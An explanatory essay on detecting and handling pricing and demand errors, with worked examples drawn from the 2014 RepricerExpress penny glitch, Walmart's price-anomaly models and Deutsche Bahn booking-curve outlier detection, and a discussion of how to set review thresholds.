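In the *Potential High Pricing Error* thread, a bookseller with a very large catalogue says that Amazon has disabled thousands of its listings, that checking them by hand is practically impossible, and that the business no longer does anything about them. For this seller, a flag now permanently removes a listing from sale. Amazon probably loses less from a wrong deactivation than the seller does, since the customer can often buy the same product from another seller. It may therefore accept more false alarms than sellers would.

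### RepricerExpress, 12 December 2014

Amazon's check is independent of the repricer, which matters because a repricer can fail to enforce the seller's minimum price. This happened in 2014 with RepricerExpress, a repricer for sellers on Amazon. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), some of its customers' prices on the UK site fell to as little as 1p between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* says that the fault affected thousands of items and that the software was meant never to price anything below the seller's minimum.

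The video games retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that it had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. Fortune reported losses of up to $30,000. In EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, a merchant claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours and expected to be bankrupt in January. These are the sellers' own figures from the first few days, and some may include orders that Amazon later cancelled.

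Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders immediately and would not charge sellers for them. Sellers who packed their own goods could also stop an order before it left the building. Sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses, through Fulfilment by Amazon, did not necessarily see each order before Amazon shipped it, and fast delivery had removed the last point at which a person might have noticed the price. Feedvisor, a competing repricer company, told EcommerceBytes that Amazon honours orders that have already shipped and that the seller bears the loss.

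The chief executive of RepricerExpress, Brendan Doherty, said the company had fixed the original issue by 8 p.m., but replacing the wrong prices already on Amazon took several more hours. At 11:08 p.m. the company was still emailing customers to say it was restoring their original prices. An operator therefore needs a saved copy of the last good prices and a quick way to put them back.

The early reports don't establish the cause, and on the Sunday it was still unclear whether the company had found it. Fortune describes a self-reinforcing loop that drove prices down to a penny. Even if that is right, it can't be the whole explanation, because a working floor would have stopped the loop. The sellers had relied on the repricer both to choose prices and to keep them within limits, and it failed at both in the same hour. When the same software sets prices and enforces the limits on them, the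 limits can fail along with the pricing.

Amazon already had rules for detecting pricing errors, but sellers could opt out of all of them at once. The week before the failure, it had told UK sellers that it would end this blanket opt-out from 14 January 2015. Sellers would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, and Amazon would apply default rules to any product without them. After the failure, Doherty advised his customers to leave Amazon's pricing alerts switched on, which suggests some had switched them off, although the reports don't give a number. Richard Stubbings speculated in Practical Ecommerce that Amazon might stop repricers from changing the price limits, so that only the seller could.

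Aura, another repricer vendor, advises against storing limits with Amazon because they may conflict with its own. If Aura's minimum is $24 and Amazon's is $26, the repricer can send a price of $25 and trigger a pricing error. Following this advice prevents some false alarms but removes the independent check that could have helped in 2014.

A seller can avoid most clashes by making the outer limit slightly wider. With a floor of $25.89 in the repricer and $24 at Amazon, ordinary repricing never reaches Amazon's limit, but Amazon can still block a penny price if the repricer fails. Both systems have to define price the same way, though. If only one includes postage, the two floors may be several dollars further apart than the seller intended.

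### "The Making of a Fly", 2011

A limit on the size of each price change would have allowed every step of a 2011 price rise that ended in the millions. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

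Eisen watched the two sellers' prices and worked out their rules, each of which makes some sense on its own. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook had no copy and needed a higher price to cover buying one from profnath if an order came in.

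Together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. The prices peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, which is again about 1.2706 times as much. Somebody had reset a price, but bordeebook's rule was still running. If both rules had continued from there, the next rounds would have looked like this:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook | Rise in each price |
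|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $106.23 | $134.97 | |
| 1 | $134.74 | $171.20 | 26.8% |
| 2 | $170.91 | $217.16 | 26.8% |
| 3 | $216.79 | $275.45 | 26.8% |

A cap of 30% a day allows all of these changes and every later one. At one round a day, the price would again exceed $23 million in about seven weeks. A second cap of 50% over any seven days would block the second round, because two rounds raise the price by 61%.

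An absolute ceiling at one seller is also enough to stop both prices from rising. If bordeebook had a ceiling of $200, its price would stop there in round two, and profnath's would settle at $199.66. But $200 may still be far too much for the book, and the ceiling won't correct that. A reader's comment on Crooked Timber's *Some restrictions apply* (2011) describes a similar result, with one offer stuck at $999.99 and another at $999.98. The system should therefore flag any price that reaches its ceiling, so that someone looks for the cause.

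Eisen points out that prices spiral up when the product of the two factors is greater than 1. The same loop lowers prices when the product is less than 1. Two kettle sellers who each undercut the other by 1% lower the price by about 2% a round, a change too small for any sensible daily cap to block. Starting at $30, they would reach the $25.89 floor in eight rounds.

### When costs change

A price floor can become outdated within months as costs change. If the kettle's cost rises from $20 to $24, the floor should rise from $25.89 to $30.59. If the floor isn't updated, the shop can lose about $2 on every kettle while the software reports that all prices are within their limits.

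An old ceiling can end up below the floor. Suppose the kettle's cost rises to $40 and the ceiling is still $45. The floor should now be $49.42, so no price satisfies both limits, and the software has to stop selling the kettle or sell it at a loss.

Sellers describe something similar with Amazon's reference prices. One contributor to *'Potential' High Pricing Error*, Seller_mS10UjVYuuGor, says Amazon often set them years ago and doesn't adjust them for inflation. Another seller, replying to Amazon's announcement of the pricing-error notices, says Amazon deactivated listings for pricing errors after the seller switched to a more expensive courier during the pandemic and raised shipping charges to match. Both accounts are anecdotes. Amazon's *Update on price gouging* says the company accounts for rising costs of goods, freight and labour and adjusts its thresholds for excessive prices, but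 this is a statement of policy and doesn't show how quickly the thresholds change.

A floor that is too low attracts no attention, unlike a ceiling that is too low, which blocks prices or stops sales. The software could recalculate the floor whenever the cost changes, but then an error in the cost record would move the floor too. A reasonable compromise is to let small cost changes update the floor automatically and send large ones to a person. For floors entered by hand, the software can flag any product whose latest invoice is newer than its floor.

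## Choosing the measurements that raise a flag

A statistical flag compares a price, cost or booking figure with what is normal for that product or flight. Someone has to choose which figures to compare, and a test can't find an error in a figure it doesn't use.

### Two simple rules

A flight's load factor is the share of its seats that the airline has sold. Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues, citing Weatherford (2019), describe an airline alert that goes off when a flight's load factor differs by more than 5 percentage points from last year's. On a plane with 180 seats, that is more than nine seats.

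This rule ignores the fares on offer. Suppose a flight had sold 90 seats at this point last year, all at $180. This year a bad forecast has kept the $120 class open, and the flight has again sold 90 seats, all at $120. The load factor is 50% in both years, so nobody gets an alert, although the airline has taken in $5,400 less. If the airline had closed the $120 class and sold 78 seats at $180, it would have earned $3,240 more than it did this year, but the load factor would have been 43% and the rule would have triggered an alert.

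Chance alone can also trigger the alert. If customers book independently of one another and a flight averages 90 bookings at this stage, the totals for two years will differ by more than nine nearly half the time. The alert can also mislead because last year may have been unusual. An airline that applied the rule in April 2021 would have compared its flights with the first weeks of the pandemic.

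The corresponding rule in online retail flags a price that is more than a few standard deviations from its historical average. The standard deviation measures how much a price typically differs from its average. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that this rule raises many false alarms because large price swings are common online.

Suppose a kettle sold for $30 on 58 of the past 60 days and $27 on two sale days. The average is $29.90 and the standard deviation about $0.54, so a limit of three standard deviations flags anything below $28.28. It will flag the next $27 sale even though the shop has charged that price before. A product that spends half its time at $20 and half at $40 has a standard deviation of $10. The same rule allows any price from $0 to $60 for that product, so a mistaken $12.99 passes.

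The number of prices makes this worse. Even if every price followed a bell curve, about 0.27% of correct prices would lie more than three standard deviations from their average. A million updates a day would produce about 2,700 false alarms, a hundred times the number of alerts that Walmart's staff resolved.

### Comparing an item's prices with one another

Walmart also wanted to find wrong costs and competitor prices, which an item's own price history can't reveal. Its system therefore compares 17 figures for the same item, including the current price, the cost, competitors' prices and the price in Walmart's physical stores, plus the average past price. Other inputs, such as whether the item is on promotion and how many units are in the pack, can explain an odd-looking price. A six-pack, for instance, should cost more than a competitor's single unit.

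A $10 gap means little for a television and a lot for a kettle, so the system uses ratios as well as differences. Plain ratios have a drawback, because a doubled price gives 2 and a halved price gives 0.5, which are not equally far from 1. Their natural logarithms, +0.69 and −0.69, are equally far from 0. Walmart's main measurement is the log ratio

r = log((x + c₁) / (cost + c₁)) + c₂

where x is a price, such as the current price or a competitor's, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that this transformation made the values look more like a bell curve.

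Walmart's simplest model, called Gaussian Naive Bayes, uses only the six most important price figures. Dividing the other five by cost gives five log ratios. For each one, the model knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ among ordinary items in the same department, since a normal markup on jewellery would be high for electronics. It then calculates the score

A = Σ (rᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Each term is the square of a ratio's distance from its normal value, in standard deviations. The formula follows from assuming that each ratio has a bell-shaped distribution and varies independently of the others. Multiplying the ratios' probability densities and taking the logarithm gives this sum, apart from constants. If a figure is missing, the model leaves out its term. An item whose score exceeds the threshold gets a flag.

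The table shows the score for the kettle whose cost somebody entered as $12 instead of $20. The example uses three ratios, with both constants set to zero and made-up normal values for the department. The terms are calculated from unrounded ratios.

| Figure divided by the $12 cost | Log ratio | μ | σ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New price, $18 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Competitor's price, $31 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 7.54 |
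| Average past price, $30 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 11.85 |
| Score | | | | 19.39 |

The new price looks normal next to the cost because the software calculated it from that cost. Only the competitor's price and the past price reveal the error. With the correct cost of $20 and a price of $30, the score would be 0.04.

The smaller mistake from earlier, a cost of $18 that leads to a price of $27, scores 1.1. If the model's assumptions held, each of the score's three terms would average 1 for correct items, so correct items would score 3 on average. The score therefore can't distinguish this error from ordinary variation.

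The terms also help a reviewer find the cause. Cost appears in every ratio, so if several terms are high, Walmart's software marks the cost as suspect. If only one is high, either the cost or the figure compared with it may be wrong. When the cost is suspect, the software also marks any figure that still looks normal relative to it. For the kettle, these rules identify the $12 cost as suspect, and then the $18 price.

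The independence assumption is a serious weakness, because an item's current, past and competitor prices usually move together. A correctly priced item that costs the retailer $20 and sells for $40, the same as its past average and a competitor's price, scores 9.8 because its markup is high for the department. The model ranks it as more suspicious than a kettle mistakenly priced at its $20 cost, which scores only 7.1 even though its past average is $30 and a competitor charges $31.

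Fitting the model to narrower groups of products helped little. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried five levels of grouping, from 7 broad divisions to 2,704 subcategories, and compared them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. All five scored between 0.24 and 0.27. They write that the 160 departments performed best, but in their results the subcategories scored slightly higher, at 0.27 against 0.26.

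### Learning from errors that people have found

The Gaussian model needs no examples of errors, which suited Walmart at first because it had few. As reviewers confirmed more errors, the company could train models to recognise them directly.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five models, three of which work without labelled errors: the Gaussian model, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the items at random, and an unusual item tends to end up alone after only a few splits. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an item's figures and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly, so a large mismatch counts as suspicious.

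The two models that learn from labelled errors use decision trees, which sort items through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages many separate trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one by one to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Unlike the Gaussian score, trees can combine conditions, such as a price far below its past average on an item that isn't on promotion.

The researchers randomly split 2,137 known errors into 1,069 for training and 1,068 for testing. They brought the test set to 1,068,000 items by adding 1,066,932 catalogue items that they assumed were correctly priced.

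| Model | Learns from labelled errors | Inputs | Precision | Recall | Time per price, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | No | 5 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 ms |
| Isolation forest | No | 121 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 29.9 ms |
| Autoencoder | No | 89 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.93 ms |
| Gradient boosting | Yes | 121 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.17 ms |
| Random forest | Yes | 121 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 215.9 ms |

The Gaussian model found about 246 of the 1,068 errors and raised about 604 false alarms, while the random forest found about 1,007 and raised about 64. Part of the difference may come from the inputs, since the Gaussian model had 5 and the random forest had 121. However, the isolation forest missed 42% of the errors even with the same 121 inputs as the tree models that learned from labelled errors.

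The test was probably easier than real use. The researchers removed items with extreme price figures from the group they assumed to be correct, but correct items with extreme figures are likely to cause false alarms. They also split the data at random, so similar errors, perhaps from the same faulty supplier file, could appear in both training and testing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a model trained on known errors may miss new kinds of error that a model trained on normal items might still find.

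The random forest raised few false alarms, but at the same rate it would raise about 1,200 every time it checked a catalogue of 20 million items.

### Why the weakest model checked prices in real time

Walmart used the Gaussian model to check prices before they went live, and combined it with the random forest for the daily check. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give speed as the main reason, since the live check had less than a millisecond for each price. The random forest took about 216 milliseconds per price when prices arrived one at a time, so a million updates would have taken 60 hours on the test machine. When it processed 1,000 prices together, it took 0.32 milliseconds per price, which was fast enough for a daily run.

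Walmart chose the Gaussian model for its live check, although gradient boosting was far more accurate and, at 0.17 milliseconds, fast enough. The shortage of labelled errors was probably part of the reason, since the Gaussian model was the first one Walmart could deploy. The company was still exploring better models for the live check when the paper appeared. A retailer that already has a couple of thousand confirmed errors could reasonably start with gradient boosting.

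Precision matters more in a live check that holds prices. At the precision in the table, about seven in ten holds would keep a correct new price from going live. Walmart limited these mistaken holds by choosing a stricter threshold in production and blocking only the most serious cases.

### Comparing whole booking curves

At travel companies, the anomaly is often in the demand, while the fares are correct. In *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management*, Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2019) look for departures whose demand differs from the forecast, for instance because the forecast didn't account for a trade fair. They compare each departure's whole booking curve, the running total of bookings from the start of sales to departure, rather than checking the load factor on one day.

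Suppose a concert greatly increases demand for a Saturday train. Bookings run ahead of normal until the cheap classes sell out, and then they slow. The train leaves full, as it does on most Saturdays, so its final load factor looks normal. But its booking curve shows the rush several weeks before departure.

The researchers measure how unusual a curve is by its functional depth. At each point in time, the software finds the shares of comparable curves above and below this one and takes the smaller share. If a train has more bookings than 97% of the others 30 days before departure, its depth at that point is 0.03. A train in the middle has a depth of about 0.5. The software then averages the depths over time, giving more weight to longer intervals and to periods when the curves are more spread out. A low average depth means the curve is unusual.

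To set the cut-off, the software draws many new samples of curves from the data, choosing central ones more often and adding a little random variation. In each sample, it finds the depth below which the lowest 1% of curves fall, and it uses the median of these depths as the cut-off. It then removes the curves below the cut-off, recalculates the depths and repeats the test until it finds no more.

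A departure still on sale has only a partial booking curve, so the researchers extend the curve to the departure date with a forecast based solely on that departure's own bookings. The forecast need not be accurate, because its purpose is to magnify differences between curves. In a simulation with 30 booking intervals, this moved the point of best performance from about 9 intervals before departure to about 16, which gives analysts more time to act. Every method did poorly very early in the sales period, when an analyst who knows about the concert is more useful than the booking data.

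### How well the curves reveal unusual demand

Rennie and colleagues tested the method on simulated departures because nobody knows for certain which real departures had unusual demand. They simulated a vehicle with 200 seats, seven fare classes and average demand of 240 customers. On the unusual departures, average demand was 12.5% or 25% higher or lower.

Each test's score is its balanced classification rate, the average of the share of unusual departures it flags and the share of ordinary ones it leaves alone. A test that flags nothing scores 0.5. On complete curves, functional depth scored between 0.91 and 0.94. A robust version of the standard-deviation rule, based on medians, scored between 0.50 and 0.54, little better than flagging nothing. The best test that examined each point in time separately reached at most 0.77. Grouping similar curves and flagging those far from the centre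 of their group reached 0.70.

Functional depth's scores of 0.92 or more for 12.5% changes in demand look too good, and the published parameters don't explain them. According to the paper, ordinary demand has a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of about 15.5, and a 12.5% rise moves the mean to 270 with the same spread. The two distributions overlap so much that even someone who knew the exact demand for every departure could score only about 0.83. For a 25% change, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.97, so those results are easier to believe.

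A test can also have a high balanced rate but low precision. Suppose a test flags 93% of unusual departures and doesn't flag 93% of ordinary ones. If 25 of 500 departures are unusual, it will find about 23 of them and raise about 33 false alarms, so its precision will be 41%.

### High demand and low demand

Most of the simpler tests detected drops in demand more easily than rises. Bookings fall when fewer people want to travel, but they may not rise when more do, because the cheap classes have closed or the seats have run out. Functional depth detected both about equally well, since a booking curve can look unusual before the classes close.

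Finding unusual demand is only worthwhile if correcting the forecast increases revenue. Rennie and colleagues compared revenue under a wrong forecast with revenue under a perfectly corrected one, using two common methods for deciding how many seats to keep for higher-paying customers. EMSRb treats demand for each fare class as separate, while EMSRb-MR allows for customers who buy the cheapest available class even if they would have paid more. The table gives the average change in revenue over three levels of demand.

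| Actual demand compared with the forecast | EMSRb | EMSRb-MR |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | +7.5% | +6.9% |
| 12.5% lower | +3.6% | +4.4% |
| 12.5% higher | −2.5% | +3.3% |
| 25% higher | −4.2% | +7.4% |

Under EMSRb, correcting a forecast that was too low reduced revenue. EMSRb tends to reserve too many seats for expensive tickets, leaving some empty. A forecast that is too low makes it reserve fewer, so the two errors partly cancel out. An airline using such a method can therefore lose money by acting on a correct flag. Rennie and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't rely on undetected errors to offset a biased method, and the sensible remedy is to fix both the method and the forecast.

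All these figures describe the best case, because the simulated correction is exactly right and in place from the start of sales. A real analyst has to estimate the size of the change after some seats have sold.

### Railway bookings

The researchers also applied the method to 1,387 booking curves from Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. The curves came from one direct connection at one departure time. Sunday and Monday trains normally fill up differently, so the researchers first removed the typical pattern for each day of the week. They also adjusted for departures with a shorter sales period.

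The test flagged 66 curves, or about 5%. Thirty matched public holidays or other known events. The other 36 may have been surprises worth finding or false alarms. Deutsche Bahn's experts reviewed the results and said most of the flagged departures would have benefited from a correction. This is encouraging, but the experts knew which curves the test had flagged, and nobody counted the unusual departures it missed.

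A single connection is also simpler than most of the network. In November 2019, only 7% of Deutsche Bahn's long-distance passengers booked a single leg, the stretch from one stop to the next. Almost half booked five legs or more. Extra passengers on one route therefore appear in the bookings for several legs, mixed with everyone else travelling on them. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues, 2021) combines the evidence from legs with similar booking patterns.

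In a simulation of a line with four legs and ten possible journeys, 10% changes in demand were hard to detect because they overlapped heavily with ordinary variation. This result is less encouraging than the one for a single connection, but it is probably a better guide to practice. The test detected drops of 50% or more almost perfectly, and drops were again slightly easier to detect than rises.

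On a real four-leg section of Deutsche Bahn's network, the test flagged 40 departures, or 11%. The researchers could attribute 23 of them to holidays or known events. Deutsche Bahn's experts estimate that they can reasonably adjust less than 1% of forecasts, so the test produces far more work than they can do.

The measurement also limits what an analyst can correct. Bookings by leg show where a train is unusually full, but not which journeys the extra passengers are making. Rennie and colleagues simulated several ways of guessing those journeys. When demand changed among passengers travelling the whole line, adjusting the forecasts for each single leg and for the end-to-end journey gained 87% of the extra revenue that perfect knowledge would have brought. But when demand changed only for a one-leg journey, adjusting the forecasts for every journey that used that leg earned less than leaving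 them alone.

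## Setting the threshold for a flag

A stricter threshold would have shortened Deutsche Bahn's list of flagged departures but also dropped some that needed a correction. An operator can set the threshold by using a rule of thumb, comparing the cost of a review with the loss it may prevent, requiring a minimum precision, or matching the number of flags to the number staff can review.

### Rules of thumb

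Accountants had to decide which exceptions to review long before online shops did. A cost variance is the difference between what a department spent and what it should have spent, and someone has to decide which variances to investigate. Koehler, in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, writes that accountants commonly treat a variance of 10% as significant and choose such cut-offs by intuition, judgment and experience. Another common rule flags any cost more than two or three standard deviations from the expected cost.

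A rule of thumb needs no record of past errors, so it may be one of the few methods available to a new shop. Everyone who applies it to the same price also gets the same answer.

A percentage threshold alone can flag trivial changes and miss large ones, because 10% of a $3 cable is 30 cents and 10% of a $3,000 television is $300. Hoang and Quick (1993), in *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds*, cite a survey of US defence contractors in which many contracts added a minimum or maximum dollar amount for this reason. A shop could likewise flag changes of 10% only if they exceed $2, and flag every change above $100. The cable's price would then have to change by more than two-thirds to be flagged, while a 4% change would be enough for the television.

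Hoang and Quick also interviewed government and contractor staff about major defence contracts. None of the interviewees used the statistical or cost-based models in the literature. They relied on experience or copied thresholds from earlier contracts. The sample was too small to show how common this was. Copying is risky in pricing too, because a threshold that suited last year's products may not suit this year's.

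Rules based on standard deviations usually assume a bell curve, in which about 5% of correct figures lie more than two standard deviations from the average. Gribbin (1989), in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances*, checked weekly labour cost variances from 14 departments of a factory. One of his tests rejected the bell curve for 6 departments when he measured the variances in dollars, and for 12 when he measured them as percentages. An operator who uses such a rule should therefore count its false alarms instead of estimating them from the bell curve.

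### Comparing the loss with the cost of a review

Let p be the chance that a price is wrong, L the loss that a review would prevent if it is wrong, and c the cost of the review. The review costs c in either case and saves L only if the price is wrong, so its average gain is pL − c. The system should raise a flag when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If a review costs $4 in staff time, a price that could lose $200 is worth reviewing when the chance of an error is above 2%. A price that could lose $20,000 is worth reviewing when that chance is above 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. In the $200 case, at exactly 2%, reviewers would examine an average of 50 prices to find one error, and the $200 saved would just cover the cost of their time. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is too low.

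L includes only the loss that a review would prevent. The full loss on the 400 kettles priced $12 too low would be $4,800. If they sell at eight an hour and the reviewer arrives after five hours, the shop has already sold 40 and the review can save at most $4,320. If reviewers recognise this kind of error only half the time, L is $2,160.

The chance p is harder to estimate because a Gaussian score, such as the 19.39 for the mistyped kettle cost, isn't a probability. An operator can convert scores into chances by grouping past reviews by score. If 60 of 400 reviewed prices with scores between 15 and 20 were wrong, p is about 15% in that range. This works only for score ranges where people have reviewed enough prices, and they rarely review any below the old threshold.

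A tree model gives a probability directly, but that probability depends on the share of errors in the training data. In Walmart's training set, known errors made up about 0.023% of items, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues considered 0.1% a reasonable share for the test set. If 0.1% is right, an item to which the uncorrected model gives a 2% chance of being an error has a true chance of about 8%.

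### When to hold the price as well

Let d be the cost of holding a correct price, for example in lost sales. The shop pays it only when the new price is correct, which has a chance of 1 − p. A hold therefore pays when

pL > c + (1 − p)d, or equivalently p > (c + d) / (L + d)

With c at $4, L at $200 and d at $20, a flag is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds 10.9%. If holding were free, the threshold would be 2%.

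An alert may still be better than a hold. Suppose a hold would prevent the full $200 loss, but an alert would prevent only $150 of it because the wrong price stays live until someone reads the alert. The alert is worth sending when p is above 2.7%. The hold prevents another $50 of loss if the price is wrong but costs $20 if the price is right, so it is better than the alert only when 50p is more than 20(1 − p), or when p is above 28.6%. The shop should leave the price alone when p is below 2.7%, send an alert when it is between 2.7% and 28.6%, and hold the price when it is above 28.6%.

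For a fast-selling download code, an alert prevents almost nothing, so the range in which it is the best choice shrinks or disappears.

### The same rule in accounting

Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke (1961), in *A use of probability and statistics in performance evaluation*, proposed this rule for cost variances. In Gribbin's account, they estimated the chance that a variance came from a process in good order, and recommended an investigation if the chance that it did not, multiplied by the benefit of a correction, exceeded the cost of investigating. *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* criticises quality-control limits for leaving out that cost and benefit.

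Dyckman objected in 1969 that the rule ignored what managers already knew, such as how often a process had gone wrong before. His model starts with the probability that the process was working properly in the last period, allows for the possibility that it has broken down since, and updates that probability with each new figure.

In pricing, the process could be a distributor's cost file. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the file is faulty, and a faulty file is ten times as likely as a sound one to contain costs like today's. The chance of a fault rises to 17%. A second day of equally suspicious costs raises it to 67%, ignoring the small chance of a new fault overnight. If checking the file costs $100 and catching a fault would prevent a $400 loss, the threshold is 25%, so the shop should check on the second day.

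In Dyckman's model, the value of a correction also depends on how long it is likely to last. If a reviewer corrects one cost by hand but the distributor's file overwrites it every night, the correction prevents only one day's loss, while repairing the file could prevent months of losses.

Hoang and Quick explain that Kaplan, in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances* (1975), criticised Dyckman for leaving out the value of waiting. Waiting provides more evidence but risks another period's loss. If the faulty file would cost the shop $10 a day, waiting after the first suspicious day costs $1.70 on average and may save a $100 check. Kaplan's 1969 model compares the cost of investigating now with the cost of waiting, but it requires heavy computation. Dittman and Prakash later replaced it with a simpler rule, under which the firm investigates when a cost exceeds a single critical value,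 and found that this gave up very little of the saving.

All these models simplify the problem in ways that matter for prices. Dyckman's and Kaplan's allow a process only two states, in order or out of order, whereas a price can be wrong by 2% or by 60%. They also assume that a firm can always correct a problem it finds. Hoang and Quick give rising prices as a counterexample, since investigating them won't bring them back down. A reviewer also can't undo a competitor's permanent price cut, but can change the shop's response to it.

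*Cost Control with Imperfect Parameter Knowledge* points out that users seldom know a model's parameters perfectly, and that the average cost when a process is out of control is particularly hard to estimate. The equivalent in pricing is L, which nobody observes when a review prevents the loss.

Some evidence suggests that simple rules do almost as well. According to Gribbin, Magee simulated seven rules in 1976 with investigation costs of $10, $30 and $50. One rule assumed perfect knowledge and served as a benchmark. Kaplan's model was the best of the others, but a rule that flagged costs more than two standard deviations above the standard came close. Jacobs compared six models in a field experiment in 1978 and found that none was consistently best, although models that used several observations did somewhat better than those that used one. His experiment measured physical quantities instead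 of dollars, so its results may not carry over to costs.

These comparisons probably understate how much the cost rule could help a large shop. A simple rule can work well when every case has similar stakes, but one pricing error may cost $10 and another $20,000, a difference that even a rough estimate of L will capture.

### Why most flags can be false

Dyckman's objection about prior knowledge applies whenever errors are rare. Suppose an airline tests 10,000 markets for a change in demand, and demand has really changed in 100 of them. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means that it flags 5% of the unchanged markets. It also has a power of 80%, so it flags 80% of the changed ones. (Power is the statisticians' name for recall.)

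| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No flag | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flags, 495 (86%) are false alarms. The 5% level is the share of unchanged markets that the test flags. Gatti Pinheiro and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the share of flags that are false. Demand would have to change in more than half of all markets for only 5% of this test's flags to be false.

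If the airline raised the threshold until only 5% of its flags were false, it would find only about 7 of the 100 changes, assuming the measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in changed and unchanged markets.

Testing the 575 flagged markets again on the next week's bookings would be more useful. If chance variations in the two weeks are independent, the second test will keep 64 real changes and about 25 false alarms, so the share of false flags falls from 86% to 28%. Retesting delays the airline's response by a week and misses another 16 real changes. It may be worthwhile for flights that leave in six months but would not be for flights that leave in three days.

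An 86% share of false alarms is not necessarily too high, either. Reviewing 575 flags at $4 each costs $2,300, or about $29 for every real change. If correcting a forecast is worth several hundred dollars, the original threshold pays for itself, as long as the airline has enough analysts to review the flags.

### Minimum precision at Walmart

A minimum precision is easier to use than the cost rule because it requires no estimate of the loss, and the operator can check it against the reviewers' verdicts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that Walmart favoured precision over recall to build trust in its system, especially at the beginning. If most early alerts are false, reviewers may stop taking them seriously.

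For the Gaussian model, Walmart chose the threshold with the highest F₀.₁ score. The general formula is

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, which gives the F1 score that the researchers used to compare models. A smaller β gives more weight to precision. The formula is easier to interpret when written with counts:

F_β = (1 + β²) × errors found / ((1 + β²) × errors found + β² × missed errors + false alarms)

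With β = 0.1, β² is 0.01, so one false alarm counts as much in the denominator as 100 missed errors. That weighting would make little sense as an estimate of costs, since missing a $200 error costs 50 times as much as a $4 review.

Choosing a threshold by its F₀.₁ score can greatly reduce the number of errors found. In the researchers' comparison of models, the Gaussian model had a precision of 29% and a recall of 23%, for an F₀.₁ score of 0.29. If a stricter threshold had a precision of 80% and a recall of 2%, its F₀.₁ score would be 0.58. Walmart's method would therefore select it, although it would find only about 21 of the 1,068 errors in the test set instead of 246. The F1 score, by contrast, would fall from 0.26 to 0.04.

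For the random forest, Walmart chose the threshold with the highest recall among those with a precision of at least 80%. This requirement was easier to meet, because the model had reached 94% precision and recall in testing. In live use, the two models' combined precision was below 80%, even after the developers corrected the reviewers' verdicts. To reach 80%, Walmart would probably have had to tighten the thresholds and miss more errors.

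This invented example shows how much money a shop can lose by requiring a minimum precision for its flags. The shop has 100,000 prices, of which 144 are wrong. Each error would cost $200, and each review costs $4. The last column shows the loss prevented minus the cost of the reviews.

| Flag scores above | Flags | Errors found | Errors missed | Precision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 18 | 126 | 90% | $3,520 |
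| 20 | 80 | 64 | 80 | 80% | $12,480 |
| 12 | 280 | 94 | 50 | 34% | $17,680 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 124 | 20 | 10% | $19,680 |

Requiring at least 80% precision sets the threshold at a score of 20. Lowering the threshold to 12 would add 200 flags, of which 30 (15%) would be real errors. Each added review would cost $4 and prevent an average loss of $30, but precision would fall to 34%. Prices with scores between 8 and 12 have a 3% chance of being wrong, which is still above the 2% that the cost rule requires.

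By requiring 80%, the shop misses 60 more errors than it would under the cost rule and gives up $7,200. But this assumes reviewers would examine 1,280 flags as carefully as 80, even though nine out of ten would be false alarms. If they stopped reading after the first hundred, the shop would lose most of the extra gain. A strict threshold is therefore easier to justify in the first months than permanently.

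### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule can also require more reviews than the staff can do. Over two months, Walmart's daily check produced more than three times as many alerts as staff resolved, and a case typically took one to two weeks.

Setting the threshold by review capacity prevents such a backlog. If the shop in the table can review 20 prices a day, it sets the threshold at 40. At that threshold it finds only 18 errors, but a person reviews every flag.

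When reviewers are scarce, c includes more than their wages, because reviewing a new case means skipping another. In the table, a price with a score above 40 has a 90% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it prevents an average loss of $180, or $176 after subtracting $4 for staff time. Reviewing a new case in its place costs $4 plus the lost $176, so c rises to $180. A price with $20,000 at stake should still replace it if the chance of an error exceeds 0.9%, but one with $200 at stake would need a chance above 90%.

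The shop can use the same calculation to decide whether to hire. Another 60 reviews a day would let it lower the threshold to 20. Those reviews would cost $240 and find 46 more errors, which would save $9,200. A shop that set its threshold by capacity alone would never notice this saving, because its reviewers would finish their list every day.

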